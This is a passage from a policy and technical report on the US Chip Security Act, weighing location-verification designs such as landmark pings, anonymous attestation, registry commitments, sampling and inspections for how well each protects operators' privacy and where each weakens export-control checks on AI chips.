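The June text of the Chip Security Act has no express exemption for foreign governments' chips, classified systems or machines without an internet connection. It exempts chips inside the United States, which would include those in most of the US military's data centers. If the United States sent a covered chip to one of its bases abroad, the requirement would apparently apply unless Commerce or another law provided otherwise.

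Huizenga's text gives Commerce some room to treat sensitive sites differently. Commerce can vary the mechanism by region and party, and it must consult the Secretary of Defense and allow for foreign laws that keep certain data within a country. It could therefore excuse an allied ministry from pings and accept something else instead, but the text would not require it to.

The waiver would be hard to use for one classified site. Before granting it, the Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers haven't dealt with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice with a detailed analysis. These conditions seem meant for a market full of foreign chips, which is unrelated to secrecy at site C.

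Another option is for a company to declare that it can account for all the chips. Under the text, US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries can do this if they keep continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The example operator is a foreign company, so Commerce would first have to decide that it was reliable. A ministry that runs its own machines might not want to give a US company that much control just to avoid pings.

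Many sensitive systems can't answer a ping from a landmark server. Some are air-gapped, so no network connects them to the outside. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the bill protects such sites because it allows on-site audits. Audits solve the technical problem, but a ministry may object more to an inspector in the building than to a ping.

CSIS warns that a missing reply doesn't prove diversion, since a chip may be behind a firewall, switched off or air-gapped. But if Commerce requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's status, and nobody has arranged an alternative for the ministry's site C, all 2,000 of its chips could appear in a report to BIS. Commercial chips would usually stop being reported once their owners fixed the fault. Chips still being reported months later would include smuggled ones and some of the most secret lawful ones.

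An exemption could also expose the site. Suppose export filings show that the operator received 24,000 chips, but a ping log contains only 22,000. If the same 2,000 are missing every month, a reader with both records may guess that they serve a sensitive customer. The gap could have an innocent cause, such as spares or a hall without power, but that would be unlikely to last for years. The blurred view of Stargate UAE had a similar weakness, since blurring a place on a map draws attention to it.

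Congress could still add an exemption to the final text. If it keeps the June wording, Commerce will have to decide how to treat these systems in its rules, and foreign ministries will have to ask for special treatment during the public consultation. To explain why a site needs it, a ministry may have to tell US officials that the site exists.

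## Ways to verify location and identity while revealing less

An export regulator needs to know at least that an operator's authorized chips are in permitted places and that nobody is using one chip's identity twice. It doesn't need to know which building the chips are in, how many arrived last month or which ones moved between sites. A verification system could withhold those details, but investigators sometimes need them, and hiding a record from one party may still leave another party holding it. It therefore helps to ask what each design hides, from whom, and which check it weakens.

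Duplicate replies matter more when chips can answer anonymously. Suppose the example operator secretly sells 500 of the 16,000 chips at site A to a smuggler. If a verifier could tell only that each reply came from some genuine chip, 500 of the remaining chips could answer twice, and the verifier would still receive 16,000 valid replies.

None of these methods shows who rents a chip, so BIS would still need a separate check on remote customers.

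### Hiding the exact location

A landmark server can check whether a chip is in a permitted region and record only yes or no. If site A is 1,500 km from the nearest restricted border, a landmark in the same metropolitan area could accept any net delay below 10 ms, which places the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. Chips 30 km and 800 km away would get the same entry. Every landmark should use the same region, because otherwise someone reading the records could narrow down a chip's location by overlapping the circles from several yes answers.

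This hides the delay from BIS and from anyone who steals the log, but the company running the landmark still measures the delay and sees the network address. BIS could no longer notice a move within the region, such as 500 chips leaving site A for a warehouse near a port.

Recording only a yes-or-no result requires no change to the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the H100 already has a protected area for running trusted code, which could support location attestation. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's system will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Either system could discard the delay measurements after checking them, but so far this is only a proposal.

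*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second processor that controls everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys.

Such a device could delay its own replies until they only just confirm that it is in the right region. At site A, adding 9 ms to a net delay of 0.3 ms would raise the distance limit from 30 to 930 km. Choosing the extra delay is harder than it looks:

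- A random delay gives little protection, because a reader can keep the shortest of many replies.
- A constant delay fails if several landmarks measure it. If one gets 9.3 ms and another 9.5 ms, subtracting them cancels the extra delay and suggests that the chip is about 20 km closer to the first landmark.
- If each chip at a site has a different delay, the chip with the shortest one gives away the most.

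The device would therefore need a separate secret delay for each landmark, and all the chips at a site would need to use the same set of delays. An operator could also delay traffic on today's servers if the verifier agreed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a regulator could assume a chip is in a restricted location if a slow reply can't rule that out. A data center 40 km from a border would then have almost no room for extra delay.

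The device could also measure its own position. It would send a random number to a landmark without identifying itself, time the signed reply and calculate the distance. It would then send the regulator a signed statement that it is in an allowed area. The regulator would learn only what the statement says, and the landmark's operator would learn that some device had sent a request.

The landmark would still see a network address. In discussing a related design, Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that an authority could refuse to answer devices that don't identify themselves.

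Self-measurement also makes a stolen key more useful. With an ordinary ping, a smuggler who has extracted a chip's key needs a computer near the landmark to reply using that key. If the regulator accepts the chip's own statement, the smuggler could sign a false statement from anywhere. Self-measurement requires a clock that the device's owner can't slow down, because a slow clock would make a distant landmark seem close.

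Current chips don't have this protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) was more cautious, and expected that determined states would be able to get around on-chip and add-on devices until much more research is done.

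A chip that can determine its location could also disable itself outside the permitted area. O'Gara and colleagues point out that enforcing the rules in the chip itself reduces the need to share data. But whoever sets the rules could then stop the chips, and a defense ministry might well prefer letting the US government know about site C to giving it the power to shut the site down.

### Showing that chips are still together

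Petrie and colleagues suggest that an operator could prove all the chips it bought for a data center are still connected to one another. Timing works well over short distances, where a net round trip of five microseconds puts two chips within 500 meters of each other. One chip at site A could answer the landmark while the other 15,999 proved they were near that chip, so the landmark would receive one delay instead of 16,000.

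Someone would still have to compare the group with a list of authorized chips, and would learn the total. Repairs are another difficulty, because site A would replace about six chips a month at the failure rate Avellar and Grunewald cite. O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely replace broken hardware in a fixed group as an open research question.

For whole data centers, this method is only a proposal. Nvidia's attestation result can already identify a GPU's connections to the switches in its server. That might help show that eight chips are together, but it would not show that 2,000 servers are in the same place.

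### Proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

An ordinary attestation includes a certificate that belongs to one chip. A group signature hides which member of a group signed. Each member has its own private key, but the verifier checks every signature with the same public key. *CACTI* (2020), a paper about replacing the puzzles that websites use to block bots, explains that a group manager can still "open" a signature and identify the signer.

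If all H100s formed one group with Nvidia as its manager, a landmark would learn only that a genuine H100 had replied, but Nvidia could still identify the chip. That ability would help an investigation, but a neocloud that worries mainly about its supplier would gain little from the scheme. Group signatures have worked in commercial hardware. Intel has used one such scheme, EPID, to attest protected programs on its processors. Nvidia's documented procedure for GPUs does not use them.

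*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) presented a method that removed the manager's ability to identify signers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, adopted the method for the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) points out that a TPM could simply present its permanent key and certificate, but its user wants privacy.

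Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Scrappy*, describe the method in steps that would also suit an AI chip:

1. **Setup.** An issuer, perhaps Nvidia, creates a public key for the group and a secret key for admitting members.
2. **Join.** The chip generates its own secret key and presents its permanent certificate once. The issuer checks that the certificate is genuine and that no chip has already joined with it. It then sends the chip a credential that only that chip can decrypt.
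3. **Sign.** For each check, the chip signs a message with its secret key and credential. The signature has a random part and a fixed part, or tag.
4. **Verify.** The verifier uses the group's public key to confirm that a member signed. It also compares the tag with those it has already received and checks a list of revoked keys.

The issuer knows which chips have joined, but it can't tell which of them made a particular signature.

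### Catching duplicates without following chips

The chip calculates the tag from its secret key and a piece of text called a basename. The same chip always gives the same tag for the same basename. If the basename changes, the new tag looks unrelated to the old one.

*Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues, 2018) includes the time period in the basename to stop one person from flooding an anonymous system with false data. A location check could use "location check, December 7, 2026" as its basename. If 500 chips at site A answered twice that day, the verifier would receive 16,000 replies but only 15,500 different tags. On December 8, every chip would have a new tag.

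Daily tags hide each chip's history but still show how many chips respond each day. In the earlier growth example, someone reading these logs would see site B grow from 5,580 to 6,000 chips in June, but not that the operator had installed 920 chips and removed 500. If site C grew by 500 in the same month, they might still guess that some chips had moved there from site B.

The period has to be long enough for the verifier to check every chip. If tags changed every hour and each chip were checked only once a day, one chip could pass as up to 24 chips. The landmarks must also use the same basename and compare tags. Akama and colleagues include a website's name so that different websites can't link their visitors. If each landmark included its own name in the same way, the landmarks would miss a key in use in two countries.

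A dishonest verifier could try to track chips by using the same basename for months. In the design of Akama and colleagues, the user's software signs only if the time period includes the present. AI chips would need a similar rule.

Tags reveal a copied key only if both devices holding it respond to the verifier. If a smuggler moves a chip to China, disconnects it from the verification system and leaves its key in a decoy, the verifier will see only one tag.

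The issuer can also weaken anonymity by making groups very small. Catarineu and colleagues warn that a dishonest issuer could do this by giving different users different public keys, and suggest that users regularly check the key the issuer publishes. Groups can also be small when the issuer is honest. If the 2,000 chips at site C were the only ones in a group for their country, any reply from that group could be traced to the ministry's site.

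### Revoking a stolen chip

With ordinary certificates, the issuer can revoke a stolen chip's certificate by publishing its number. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) explains that anonymous signatures make this harder because they don't identify the signer.

If someone has extracted and published a chip's secret key, the verifier can calculate that key's tag for the current period and reject any reply that contains it. The verifier can't do this if the thief keeps the key secret. In that case, EPID allows the revocation list to include an earlier signature from the suspect chip instead, and each chip that signs later proves that it didn't make that signature.

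The issuer can also replace the group key regularly, so that every chip must rejoin with its permanent certificate. If the issuer changed the key every quarter, a stolen chip might keep answering for up to three months. Each renewal would also show the issuer which chips were still active, though not which replies they had sent.

A revocation list could itself help someone connect different periods. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* describes a system that recalculates the list for each period to prevent this.

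Anonymous attestation also makes missing chips harder to identify. If 15,990 of 16,000 chips respond, BIS can tell that 10 are missing but not which ones. In an ordinary group signature scheme, the group manager could open the signatures to see which chips responded and work out which are missing. With Direct Anonymous Attestation, BIS would have to ask the operator or send an inspector.

### Why anonymous signatures are hard to use in a ping

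Akama and colleagues built a working system with an off-the-shelf TPM, which took about 243 ms to produce a proof. Adding that delay to a ping would raise the distance limit by 24,300 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth. The landmark could subtract the usual processing time. But a smartphone in the same experiments took 26 ms, and someone who had extracted the key and ran it on hardware that fast would save enough time to hide a chip anywhere in the world.

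In a better design, the chip would sign before the timed exchange. It would choose a random secret and anonymously sign a digest of it. During the exchange, it would answer the landmark's challenge with a very quick calculation using the secret. It would reveal the secret afterwards so that the landmark could check the answer. The chip would have to keep the secret from its operator until the exchange ended, or a computer closer to the landmark could answer instead.

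The network address is harder to hide, and it may identify the operator even if the signature doesn't. Catarineu and colleagues sent messages through Tor, which hides users' addresses by passing their traffic through several relays, and 95% arrived within four seconds. That is too slow for a location check, since a four-second ping would allow for a distance of 400,000 km. Timed pings need a direct connection, so the landmark will usually receive the address the reply came from. It could delete the address before passing on the result, but the operator would have to trust it to do so.

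Physical fingerprints would undermine the anonymity too. Tee and Happel suggest deterring cheats by threatening fingerprinting tests they haven't seen before. A verifier that already had a chip's results for such a test could recognize the chip even if it signed anonymously, and an operator might not know in advance which tests would identify its chips.

Anonymous attestation also has to work correctly in the hardware. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues) reports severe shortcomings in the TPM 2.0 interfaces for it and errors in the published proofs of their security. The documented procedure for attesting an Nvidia GPU still uses a certificate specific to that GPU. A server's TPM could sign for the GPUs inside, but a smuggler might remove the GPUs and leave the TPM behind.

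### Hiding the contents of a registry

O'Gara and colleagues propose putting each chip's public key in a registry so that a verifier could match replies to an ownership record. That would make checking easy, but anyone who stole the registry could read it too. The registry could instead store a cryptographic commitment to each entry, which is a sealed version of it.

To make a cryptographic commitment to a registry entry, the seller combines the chip's serial number, owner and authorized site with a long random number called a salt, then puts the result through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short digest. The registry stores the digest, while the seller and operator keep the entry and the salt. When an inspector asks about the chip, the operator reveals both, and the inspector recalculates the digest and compares it with the stored one. The operator can't change the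 entry without being detected, because a different entry would give a different digest.

A hash without a salt gives little protection if someone can guess the data. Suppose a serial number has ten unpredictable digits and the owner and site are already known. A computer that tests a billion hashes a second could try all 10 billion possibilities in 10 seconds. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the same computer would need around 10²² years to try them all.

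The salt has to be secret, unlike the salts that websites commonly store alongside users' passwords. If the registry stored a different salt beside each digest, an attacker would have to guess each chip's serial number separately, but at 10 seconds per chip could still recover all 16,000 serial numbers at site A in less than two days.

Salted commitments weaken the check for duplicates, because two operators could register the same chip with different salts and nobody comparing the digests would notice. A keyed hash solves this by using one secret for the whole registry, so the same serial number always gives the same result. But whoever holds the secret can test guesses at any chip's serial number, so operators would have to trust that party.

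If an operator goes bankrupt and loses its salts, investigators may be unable to read its entries. Keeping a copy of the salts with an auditor or court would prevent this, but thieves could target that copy too.

The number of entries can also reveal the size of a fleet. If the example operator's list has 24,000 digests, a reader can tell that the operator has 24,000 chips without opening any digest. The registry could hide this by adding blank entries to bring every mid-sized operator's list to 32,768. The blanks also need salts, and the seller or registry has to create the blanks, because an operator that could declare an entry blank could do so for a chip it had smuggled.

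Padding with blank entries hides the number of real ones only from people who can't open the entries. A regulator that opened 300 entries at random and found about 80 blanks could estimate that roughly 24,000 of all the entries were real.

Cryptographic commitments are well established and work with any chip that has a serial number, but their use in chip registries is only a proposal. They also hide little if every ping still carries a permanent certificate and somebody keeps the log.

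### Checking a sample

An auditor doesn't have to check every chip to have a good chance of detecting diversion. If 1% of the chips are missing, each random pick has a 99% chance of being a chip that is still there. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

For 300 checks, that gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A smaller diversion takes more checks to find:

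| Share missing | Missing chips at site A | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | About 60 |
| 1% | 160 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 16 | About 3,000 |

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing rather than fleet size, so about 300 would do for a site with 16,000 chips or one with a million. The auditor must pick from the complete list of chips, and the operator must not be able to predict or replace the picks. A chip that fails to answer may just be under repair. If 1% of an honest operator's chips are usually offline, an auditor should expect about three failures in 300 checks and give the operator a chance to explain them.

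If chips kept the same identities over time, other parties could use these samples to estimate the total number of chips by the repeat-sampling method described earlier. If 300 of site A's chips responded to a landmark each month, the landmark's operator could estimate the site's total to within about 5% after a year.

Giving each chip a new pseudonymous tag every round would prevent this. Before each round, the auditor could pick 300 chips from the list, and each would use its permanent certificate to tell the auditor its tag. The landmark would see only the tags, which would change every month, so it couldn't recognize a chip it had seen before. The auditor would still know the total number of chips and could tell which one had failed. Random sampling already works with chips that can attest, but these anonymous tags would need support that isn't documented for current GPUs.

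Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which also check only a sample of chips. These requests don't reveal which building a chip came from or what it was doing, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock. But if 1% of chips had been diverted, requesting 20 would have only an 18% chance of detecting it, and shipping 300 chips would cost far more than pinging them. A defense ministry might also refuse to send out a chip that had processed secret data.

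### Who does the checking, and what they keep

An independent auditor could examine detailed records and send BIS only a pass-or-fail result. This would hide an operator's inventory and customers from the government, but an auditor with many clients could become a valuable target. BIS would also find it harder to catch a careless or dishonest auditor unless it rechecked some sites.

The procedure Avellar and Grunewald propose would protect operators less than that, because auditors would upload their evidence to BIS, including photographs marked with the time and coordinates. To keep the details private, the auditor would have to hold them and show BIS only what it needed to resolve a problem. BIS would also have to set up its accreditation system first.

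An operator could also keep the detailed log and send an auditor only a cryptographic digest of it each night. The digest would conceal the log's contents, but if the operator altered an old entry, the log would no longer match the digest the auditor held. Officials could demand the log when they had grounds for suspicion, but couldn't search it for patterns beforehand. Nvidia's agent can already save readings locally.

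Even then, an official might not need a copy. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the verifier's representative read workload records in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember. An operator could use the same arrangement for a rack map.

Deleting records early keeps anyone from misusing them later, including the company that collected them. Catarineu and colleagues warn of hackers, subpoenas, disgruntled employees and companies that sell their data in bankruptcy. In the system Akama and colleagues built, a verifier needs its tags only to catch duplicates within a given period, so it can delete them as soon as that period ends.

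A landmark could do the same, keeping failed checks for an investigation and deleting passed ones after, say, 30 days. This would stop a reader from combining a year of pings to locate site A more precisely. It would also delete evidence that investigators might need if they learned of a diversion six months later. Fleet Intelligence already lets customers shorten its retention period.

On-site inspection works with any chip, including those at offline sites such as site C. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could begin inspections immediately if they had access. An inspector can see chips still in their boxes or switched off and can test whether a server is real, neither of which a ping can do. But the inspector may also see security doors, cooling equipment, tenants' names on racks, and other companies' machines.

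Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen chips and cryptographic attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine. At site C, an inspector could bring a verifier into the building, test 300 chips without connecting them to the internet and leave with only the result. The ministry would have to admit the inspector, but it could cover unrelated equipment and keep the log on site.

Video can replace some visits. Staff could carry a camera through the data center and follow an auditor's instructions, or the operator could install fixed cameras. Avellar and Grunewald rate fixed cameras as "Relatively Invasive", but only during setup. Fixed cameras could reveal more about a lawful operator than a walkthrough, because they would keep showing who entered and when equipment moved. Both methods would also need safeguards against AI-generated video.

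Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining these methods, with pings as a first check and video or inspections if something looks wrong. Lawful operators would then receive few inspections, as long as repairs and network faults didn't regularly cause false alarms. But checks of declared chips and sites can miss undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on facility inspections in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. A complete list of chips to check would still have to come from export records.

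### How the designs compare

| Design | What it hides, and from whom | Which check it weakens | Status and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no location result | Exact delay, from BIS and log thieves; the landmark still sees it | Noticing moves within the region | Proposed; basic pings prototyped on H100s |
| Added reply delay | Exact distance, from landmarks | Location near borders; moves within the region | Proposed; possible on current servers if the verifier agrees |
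| Self-measured position | Location, from the regulator; identity, from the landmark, except for the network address | Protection against stolen keys | Proposed; current chips lack the secure device |
| Proof that chips are together | Individual delays, from the landmark | Tracking replacements | Proposed; current chips might support it within one server |
| Group signatures | Chip identity, from verifiers but not the group manager | Recognizing a chip without the manager's help | Deployed on some Intel processors; not documented for Nvidia GPUs |
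| Direct Anonymous Attestation with daily tags | Chip identity and history, from verifiers and the issuer | Identifying missing chips | Supported by TPMs and prototyped for websites; not documented for Nvidia GPUs |
| Salted commitments | Registry contents, from anyone without the salts; padding also hides fleet size | Finding duplicate entries | Established cryptography, proposed for chip registries; works with any chip |
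| Samples with fresh pseudonyms | Fleet size, from the landmark but not the auditor | Finding very small diversions | Proposed; current GPUs support ordinary sampling only |
| Independent auditors | Detailed records, from BIS | BIS's ability to recheck results | Proposed; no accreditation system; works with any chip |
| Operator-held logs | Detailed records, from everyone else unless officials demand them | Searching for suspicious patterns | Local storage deployed; nightly digests proposed |
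| Short retention | Older records, from everyone | Investigating old diversions | Available in Fleet Intelligence; audit rules unclear |
| On-site inspection | Activity between visits, from BIS; the inspector sees the building | Continuous monitoring | Deployed; works with any chip, including offline ones |
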